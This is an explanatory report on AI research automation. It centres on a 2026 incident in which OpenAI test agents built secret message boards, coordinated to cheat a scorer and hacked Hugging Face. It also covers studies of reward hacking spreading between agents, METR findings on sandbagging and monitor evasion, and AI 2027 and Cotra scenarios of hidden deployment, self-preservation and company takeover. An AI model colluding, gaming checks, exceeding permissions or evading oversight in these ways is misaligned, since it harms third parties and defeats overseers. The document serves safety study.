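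OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these results. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models give to the word fragment that actually comes next now rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% a year at the earlier rate.

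*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this a remarkable acceleration, and it is evidence that OpenAI's basic models are improving faster. It would be surprising if the company had only carried on as before, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. But the sevenfold figure is not a progress multiplier, because a lower loss can come from more chips, more or better data, or better algorithms, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

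The change in slope also overstates how much OpenAI sped up, because the line before 2026 understates how fast it was already progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through the later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. When Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he also warned that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

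The measurement itself may be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this.

A simpler explanation than automated research also fits METR's curve. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. A model known internally as Spud came out around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then quickly use computing power that its earlier pretraining had left idle. On this account, the curve bent because the results of mostly human research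 arrived together. The commenter does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

The dates support this account for the start of the acceleration. OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its research staff until June 2026, four months after the bend. Research for a model finishes months before its release, so the ideas behind the first of the better models probably date from 2025, when agents were doing far less. Agents could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Pachocki expects the large effect later. According to Lorica, he thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

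## How copies have coordinated without permission

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked together because OpenAI's staff had put them in groups and let them message one another. Two months earlier, about 1,200 of the company's agents had organised themselves during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI meant each one to take alone. They found a shared channel and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

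OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report on August 26, 2026. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to make so much detail public. But the company set the dates and questions the investigators could cover, and it could redact anything not already public. The investigators say that, apart from what they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some readers still object to calling the work independent, since OpenAI decides whether to invite the same people back.

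### From a note to a message board

The agents' habit of leaving messages began in training. On May 12, an agent that could not find a file left a note on a shared internal service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents came across such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks they carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. Training then rewarded some attempts that used improvised channels, which made the behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

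In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents were also allowed to generate so much text that they could spend days looking for another way to pass.

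On the evening of July 8, an agent with a hopeless task posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part, sending nearly 60 messages or files each. By comparison, the Navier–Stokes agents sent roughly 270 each, over a channel OpenAI had given them. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

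Within hours, the agents knew how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had concluded from the paper that describes ExploitGym that a second check would look at how each agent got its answer, and hundreds of them spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed at once. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but here newcomers also picked up this mistake from the agents already on the board.

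### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task arrived. It had a much larger budget, so the first agent sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The second agent became the board's main coordinator. It divided the search for a way past the imagined check into several lines of work and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of them on. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with this coordinator.

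Yet this one agent sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to 5% by July 11, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping it would probably not have stopped the group. But activity fell sharply after the group lost many coordinators at once. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and by then all eleven of the attack's leading coordinators were gone.

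The agents also made rules for working together. One could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a plan. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file went quiet. A teammate looked up what the team had done during an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and took over only when nobody objected. The rules worked badly elsewhere, as when one agent invited objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. On July 13, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check the sender. At least 19 were doing this by the end of the day, and a later group of agents that rediscovered the board did the same.

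It is unclear how much this organisation achieved. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell useful coordination from distraction. The investigators also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. These copies often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

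### Agents that gave up their own task

Some of the group's experiments could prevent an agent from finishing its own task, so the coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk. One volunteer tried a test that could crash its own run, then stopped posting. Over the next ten minutes, the others decided the volunteer was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

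Another agent promised to run a similar experiment, writing in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay for two hours. A third agent pressed it to "please honor commit", arguing that its own chance of passing was already gone and that the result would help hundreds of others. The second agent seems to have agreed, though the investigators could not confirm that it went ahead.

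OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. Some readers find this description exaggerated. They think each agent was trying very hard to complete its task, and other agents were useful for doing that.

Much of the evidence fits this plainer account. Many agents believed that they had already failed because they had seen the answer improperly, so they had little to lose by giving up the task. One that agreed to end its run early reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The investigators also had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 expressed a wish to help other agents or return a favour. The investigators did not check these labels closely.

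Self-interest does not explain all of the coordination, though. Some agents set up experiments whose results would arrive only after those agents had stopped running, so only other agents could use them. The investigators did not notice any agents using others' discoveries without contributing.

How to prevent this cooperation depends on which explanation is right. If the agents cooperated only because their tasks were impossible, OpenAI could remove their reason to cooperate by repairing ExploitGym. If training has made them generally ready to help other agents, they may cooperate on other things too. The notes in May came from unrelated training tasks, one of which needed a protein database, so repairing ExploitGym alone would probably not be enough.

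### Why so many joined and none raised an alarm

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. It began on July 10 and spread quickly after a breakthrough early the next morning. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack, and agents had specialised in different parts of it. They reached some of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories before the company locked them out on July 13.

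Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One that did so then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data. A second agent vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first obeyed. The second agent objected to deceiving a person even though its own discoveries had started the break-in at a company.

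None of the agents tried to tell a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to what the others were doing, and found between three and six. Some of these treated reporting as outside their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the right ones to report to.

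### What people noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this behaviour almost two months before they understood it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left the first notes for one another | |
| May 26 | Reached the public internet | An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents but let the run go on |
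| July 4–5 | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff investigated and took the service offline |
| July 7–8 | Set up new message boards | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| July 10–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | OpenAI received another alert and began stopping the runs |
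| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model |

On June 27, the responders knew that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After the outage on July 4, the company found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. It treated this as a security fault, fixed it and switched to a fresh installation, which erased the messages. The incident response leaders did not yet realise how significant the agents' communication was.

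After the tests resumed, the agents built new boards within two days. Erasing the old messages had not changed the weights, and training had already made the main model more likely to look for such channels.

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came on July 19, which was 22 days after the June alert. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. By July 23, they had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down. On July 29 they found one more version and stopped it too, which shows that a company can own or rent every chip and still lack a complete list of what is running on them.

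Outsiders know least about the administrator access of July 19, which covered a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research environment. On the same day, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model regained control of the shared service by using material that earlier agents had left there. Wijk and colleagues examined none of this because the period they could study ended on July 13. They add that agents could have changed or deleted records after that date, including messages in their own copy of the board.

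These tests measured the most the models could do, so OpenAI had left out the safeguards that protect its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software for Codex cut the tendency to break into outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how customers' agents behave.

It is stronger evidence about populations inside a company, where research runs often lack those safeguards. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly in internal coding work. It has since extended the monitoring to training and testing, and says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, when it knew what to look for.

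### Where the copies were running

The agents ran programs on Hugging Face's machines, used computing space that a customer of another company had rented, and stored files in a stranger's account on a third service. On the public evidence, the model itself stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and neither report mentions weights leaving the company. As far as anyone has shown, the model did not escape, and the agents did not replicate autonomously, since OpenAI had launched them.

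It is harder to say whether the group was sanctioned. Staff had started and permitted the runs but had not permitted the agents to work together, and they did not learn that the company's own agents were probably behind the attack until a week after it ended. A list of running copies would have shown nothing wrong, because each agent was on the company's own machines and working on a test that staff had assigned.

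Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its systems but could not stop them. Six days later, agents were taking control of machines inside OpenAI. Only OpenAI could end the runs, and it did so once its staff decided they had to.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

The incident alone cannot show how strongly the agents influenced one another, because nobody ran the same test without a message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) makes comparisons of this kind for a milder offence. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded each one's design and predictions in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.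 Vaid counted agents as cheating if they wrote code merely to pass the faulty test.

In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it, and what they read made a large difference.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
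| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a large network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a large network, at least one cheating neighbour, with no labels | 44% |

The last two rows come from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Some of the gap between 44% and 2% may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its neighbours too. Vaid's experiments that changed only what an agent saw are better evidence that agents copy one another.

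In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Agents seem to have taken the description of the check as permission to exploit it.

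Warnings helped most when they came early. When the record showed a cheat without a label and an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated. When the system had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. The successful veto of the email in the OpenAI incident also came before anyone had acted.

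Most of these results come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

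The influence was strongest within a single context. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting new contexts may therefore remove much of a bad example's effect, as long as the example does not remain in a shared record or enter the next model's training. At OpenAI, the agents shared a record that lasted for days, and training had already rewarded some of the behaviour.

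## Whether control can be lost while every copy stays inside

OpenAI was able to end the runs of July 2026 because the agents were on its own machines and its staff eventually understood what the agents were doing. Some researchers think a company could lose that ability while still owning every machine. Control here means the staff can find out what the copies are doing, change it and stop them.

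The argument has four steps. First, people hand over more and more of the research to the copies. Second, they can follow less and less of what the copies do. Third, the copies help build the models that replace them, and so influence what those models are like. Fourth, the company depends on the copies so heavily that its leaders will not stop them. None of this requires any weights to leave the company. Each step could fail, though, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

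### Handing over the research

So far, companies have mostly let AI agents carry out research, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why companies handed over this part first. Agents finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but they are much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

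A manager who delegates work can keep control by judging the results and correcting the work. The danger begins when the manager has nothing useful to add. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by June 2027 researchers who suggest an idea often hear immediately that the copies tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. By September, the company's staff oversee the AIs roughly as its board of directors oversees the staff. A board can dismiss the management, but it mostly knows what the management chooses to tell it.

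### Reading what the copies write

Lermen estimates how much of the copies' work people could check by reading it. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds = 864 billion tokens a day

Now suppose 1,000 people do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Averaged over the week, that comes to:

1,000 × 250 × 2,400 minutes ÷ 7 = 86 million words a day

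If a word counts as one token, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

The speed of 1,000 tokens a second is high. It comes from a test of Nvidia's chips on a model from Meta, whereas customers get GPT-6 Astra at 66 tokens a second. But even at 50 tokens a second, the agents still write about 500 times as much as the people can read, or a little under 400 times if a hundred words make 130 tokens. At OpenAI's latest ratio of 1,900 round-the-clock agents for every thousand researchers, agents as fast as GPT-6 Astra could already write about 100 times as much as those researchers could read if they did nothing else.

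Lermen expects the gap to grow about a hundredfold in four years. That assumes the number of agents rises with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, while the company keeps the same 1,000 readers.

A gap of this kind is not yet a loss of control. No research director reads everything that human researchers write either, and most of what agents write is routine. Staff could read a random sample, which works well against common faults. With 10,000 agents at the slower speed, the 1,000 readers could read the full output of about 20 agents. If 1% of the agents were misbehaving and the readers chose 20 new agents at random each day, they would have an 87% chance of picking at least one misbehaving agent within ten days. If only one agent were misbehaving, the chance would be 2%. Agents that staff don't know about would never appear in the sample.

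The readers would also have to stay alert. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which people checked less carefully after the first few rounds went well. False alarms also make people less careful. Even when an alarm is correct, it does not show how to repair the model.

Companies therefore use other AI systems to do most of the reading. A monitor can summarise thousands of pages, or weaker monitors can pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, so that people see only what remains. This handles the volume, but staff must then trust the monitor, because they have no practical way to notice if it leaves something out of the summary. Lermen points out that alignment research is still trying to produce a reliably honest overseer.

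The monitor is often closely related to the model it watches. According to 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026), AI companies use their own models as monitors because getting permission to use a rival's is a hassle. A company can test a monitor by giving it invented examples of misconduct and counting how many it flags. This test is informative only if the monitor cannot tell invented examples from real ones, and models are getting better at recognising tests. In about 1% of transcripts, the model Mythos Preview mentioned that it was being tested, according to Anthropic figures that Lermen collects. A tool that examines the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%.

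For now, models work through hard problems in readable text, which is a great advantage for monitors. METR found that the most capable model at each of the four companies it studied in early 2026 could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The transcripts from July, in which agents openly discussed breaking the rules, show how useful this is. The advantage may not last, because researchers have built experimental models that reason in lists of numbers, and an automated researcher looking for efficiency might develop that design further. The company's leaders would then have to turn down a faster model to keep one they could monitor.

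### Building the next model

Agents that write training code and produce training data influence the next model, whether or not they intend to. If an agent builds a set of practice tasks and fails to notice that some are impossible, the next model may learn to cheat on them. OpenAI's training had already rewarded agents for using improvised message channels, though no agent had planned it.

Lermen argues that automation will also improve the models' abilities faster than their alignment, because abilities are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Nobody has a comparable score for honesty or for a lack of interest in power, and it is still partly unclear what those terms should mean. This contrast is slightly overstated, because agents also cheat on coding tests, and teams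 of Claude copies have made progress on some alignment problems, though they relied on a score that people had built.

Models might also influence their successors deliberately. That would be more worrying than passing on bad habits, but there is much less evidence for it. A population that wanted its successor to share its aims would have to change the training data or code without being noticed, and the effect would have to last through the rest of training. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

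### The story in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which, by September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do nearly all of OpenBrain's research. Their training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, which the company could check only in narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up with drives to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and with almost no concern for what people want. A single copy does not mind being switched off, since this happens constantly during the work, but the population as a whole acts to preserve itself, much as an organisation does while its employees come and go.

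Agent-4 does not try to leave its data centre, because it has more to gain by staying. As long as it seems loyal, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. It does most of its assigned work well, but holds back on research that would lead to its replacement and on the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

Older Agent-3 copies, which monitor Agent-4, find the first clue. When they add random noise to Agent-4's workings, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as though it had been putting effort into doing them badly. Tools that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no work-related reason to. By then, Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's daily business, including its cybersecurity. The safety team wants to stop using it and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system,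 even if the new system is less capable. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

After an employee leaks the safety team's memo, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop Agent-4, and the scenario splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. People still have the power to stop Agent-4, and they have evidence against it, though no proof. But the company now depends on it so much that stopping it would be a major loss.

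The story shows how the four steps could fit together, but not that they will. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their account of Agent-4's goals best-guess speculation. They also assume that by spring 2027 the models reason in a form people cannot read. They write that if the automated researchers still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic. METR's finding about readable reasoning supports the optimistic version as of early 2026.

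Real companies have not become this dependent. OpenAI could withdraw the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and continue its research with other models. A company whose copies did all the research and also ran its security would find it much harder to withdraw them.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides the most direct evidence about what agents could have done inside the companies that run them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with the company on what private information could be published, and then released a joint assessment. Because METR studied companies instead of single models,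 it could cover systems the public had never seen and plan to repeat the exercise regularly.

METR examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it going, and divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

*Means* covers what the agents could do. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about the agents' real work. It found that the agents were very good at programming but had poor judgement. 80,000 Hours gives examples of poor judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, and was told to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. In an experiment by Andon Labs, an AI managing a San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

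*Motive* covers whether agents would try, which METR judged more from incidents than from theories about what AIs want. On one programming task, when METR made it hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, an agent obtained the answer key and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. In the most relevant case, which concerned computing power, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular paid AI service, found that the account had run out of credit, and searched the internet for a free substitute. An agent that runs short of resources during a task therefore has a reason to take more, even if its only aim is to finish the task.

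*Opportunity* covers whether the company's safeguards would stop it. Real monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard.

METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a sizable one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

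METR did not find a rogue deployment at any of the companies, but it acknowledged limits to the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. The companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

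These limitations make the report less useful for judging any one company than for judging the general level of risk. A bigger problem is that the limits METR found in the spring may already be out of date, because agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to a research cluster four months after the assessment.

### From a hidden deployment to control of the company

Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead METR's assessment and later investigated the July attack, drew a much more alarming conclusion from it. Platformer reported that she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with taking over the AI company. She was comparing the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed, but many readers took her remark as a forecast. She thought another similar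 jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a secret deployment running inside the company.

Cotra later explained the route at length in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. It starts when agents gain an ordinary employee's permissions and use them to launch more agents. The July agents each had a budget and an assigned task, and in the period Cotra studied they lacked permission to start others. Agents that no person had launched would have no such budget, and they could switch off their own monitoring. At first, their purpose might be only to help other agents cheat.

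A group of 100 to 10,000 copies could be hard to detect. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, 300,000 automated researchers use 6% of the company's compute, so 10,000 would use 0.2%. The hidden group would then recruit new models as the company finished training them, either by sending them instructions or by tampering with their training data. It would also weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would be giving more of its work to AI, including models the group had already recruited. Eventually the group could control the company and the development of later models. If governments and armies had come to rely on those models, it might control them too.

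Cotra thinks agents will quite likely be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment within six months, unless companies greatly improve their security. Her estimate covers only the start of this process, not a takeover.

Her strongest argument is that people would miss the signs. Current agents are sloppy, so staff who notice a strange omission in a report will usually assume it is an ordinary mistake. In her own investigation, a deliberate omission by the AI that read the transcripts would have looked much like a careless one. At a company where thousands of agents produce reports every day, few people would have time to follow up on small contradictions.

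Cotra's case is weaker on whether agents could stay hidden for long. The July agents barely thought about people, and their conspicuous activity set off the alert that led to their shutdown. Cotra thinks they were careless because they expected an automatic scorer to check their work. She thinks they would have tried to fool people if they had expected people to check it, and that reading staff messages and keeping quiet is not obviously harder than what they did. Nobody can test this on the same model, because OpenAI has withdrawn it.

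METR's spring assessment suggests that keeping a secret deployment hidden is harder than Cotra implies. Agents can fail thousands of times to fool a scorer without much harm to the group, but one careless act can expose a secret deployment. Its agents would have to keep transcripts, billing records and network logs consistent with one another for months. METR found agents weakest at work that a single mistake can ruin. Companies are trying hard to correct this weakness because it also makes agents less useful, so it offers protection only as long as those efforts fail.

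### The off switch

However well a population of AI copies hides inside the company, people can still cut its power. The hostile AIs in Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes therefore need an "AI headquarters", his name for property that is safe from shutdown. He thought a modest amount would be enough. The authorities would find it hard to identify a site that officially belonged to a human ally, and they might hesitate to attack one with enough weapons or supporters.

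In Lermen's sketch of an unrecoverable failure, the AI system also spreads outside the company. It first deceives the staff and disables their monitoring, then raises money and rents servers elsewhere, so that closing one data centre no longer stops it. Until then, staff could still shut down the whole site, if they had a mechanism the system had not disabled. Even after that, people could cut the power to many data centres at once. Lermen considers the failure final only when robots can maintain the data centres and protect their electricity supply, which needs abilities no current system has.

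In Cotra's route, the copies need no separate headquarters, because people would protect the servers they run on. A company would not want to close the data centre that did its research, and a government would not want to switch off models that its army relied on. Dependence could protect the copies, as property does, but less securely, because people can change their minds about what they are willing to give up.

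An off switch is useful only if someone notices the danger, decides to act and can reach every copy. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff took far longer to understand the danger than to stop the agents. The company lost control for weeks, then regained it. For the loss to become permanent, the copies would have to hide much better than they did, or people would have to decide that they needed the copies too much to stop them.

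### Copies that obey

A population of copies that obeys every instruction creates a different danger, because a few people may control it. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed help from many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse, leak the plan or quit. In its work on AI-enabled coups, Forethought argues that AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps to build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

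The leaders of an AI company would be unusually well placed to do these things because they decide who may instruct the copies. They would also gain from having fewer human employees. In AI 2027, for example, an employee leaks the memo about Agent-4 to the press, and employee protests stop the White House from replacing the company's chief executive. Obedient copies in those jobs would have kept the memo secret and would not have protested.

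A million copies with the same training would also probably respond to an immoral order in much the same way, without the disagreement that makes a large human organisation hard to command. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. He counted these as about ten minds in total, which would "get to decide almost everything". He also thought it would be unacceptable for the public to learn six months late that a company had a "corporation within a corporation" of AIs doing its research.

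For now, this danger has practical limits. Copies in a data centre cannot arrest anyone or hold a building, and their owners depend on chip suppliers, power companies and the law. The limits would weaken if armies and governments gave AI systems the work that soldiers and officials now do. Kokotajlo also points out that nobody yet knows how to set a model's values reliably, so the copies might not obey someone who planned to rule through them.

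Keeping the copies obedient can conflict with preventing a coup by the people who control them. Training copies to follow every instruction makes them easier for the company to control, but also more useful to an executive who wants to abuse that control. Training them to refuse illegal orders, even from the chief executive, gives some protection against a coup, but it also means they will sometimes resist the people in charge, and they may misjudge when to do so.

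Rules about who can approve an action avoid some of this conflict. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two users to approve any access to model weights. Such a rule can stop a rogue agent or a single executive, as long as both approvers are people who are free to refuse.

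## Whether "proliferation" should mean leaving human control

Arms-control specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, from vertical proliferation, the growth of a country's existing arsenal. Writers on AI usually write only "proliferation". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, refers to "a world of continual frontier AI proliferation", which seems to mean that more and more laboratories can build advanced systems. The same word could describe an AI that copies itself across stolen machines, or a company that goes from 2,000 research agents to 300,000 without moving any files out of its data centres.

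These situations differ in how many copies are running, whose hardware they run on, whether anyone permitted them and whether people can stop them. "Proliferation" tends to suggest a problem in all four respects, but a population can have a problem in only one. More exact terms each cover only some of the four.

| Term | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in numbers | More copies are running | Whose hardware they use, who permitted them, whether people can stop them |
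| Escape | A model's own action has put its weights on hardware the developer does not control | How many copies there are |
| Autonomous replication | An AI obtains hardware and runs more copies of itself without human help | Whether it has left the developer's machines |
| Rogue deployment | Agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission | Where they run and how hard they are to stop |
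| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Where it runs and who started it |

The last definition follows OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The definition applies wherever the model runs, and it also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that stole a file could therefore meet the definition even if staff could stop it in seconds.

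Journalists use "escape" more loosely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls the research model in the July attack "the model that escaped". Its agents did break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment where they were supposed to work. On the public evidence, though, the weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so this was not an escape in the stricter sense.

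### Permission and place

Permission and place are the easiest of the four features to check, and together they give four kinds of population.

| | On hardware the developer controls | On hardware the developer does not control |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | A company's research agents | Copies of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download |
| **Not permitted** | A rogue deployment, such as agents that other agents launched secretly with an employee's login | An escaped replicator that spreads from one machine to the next |

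Real cases can be hard to classify. The July agents had permission to run but not to work together, and they stayed on OpenAI's chips while acting on other companies' computers. Whether copies are authorized also depends on whose permission counts. When spies steal Agent-2 in the scenario *AI 2027*, the developer has not agreed to the new copies, but the government that runs them has, and it can switch them off.

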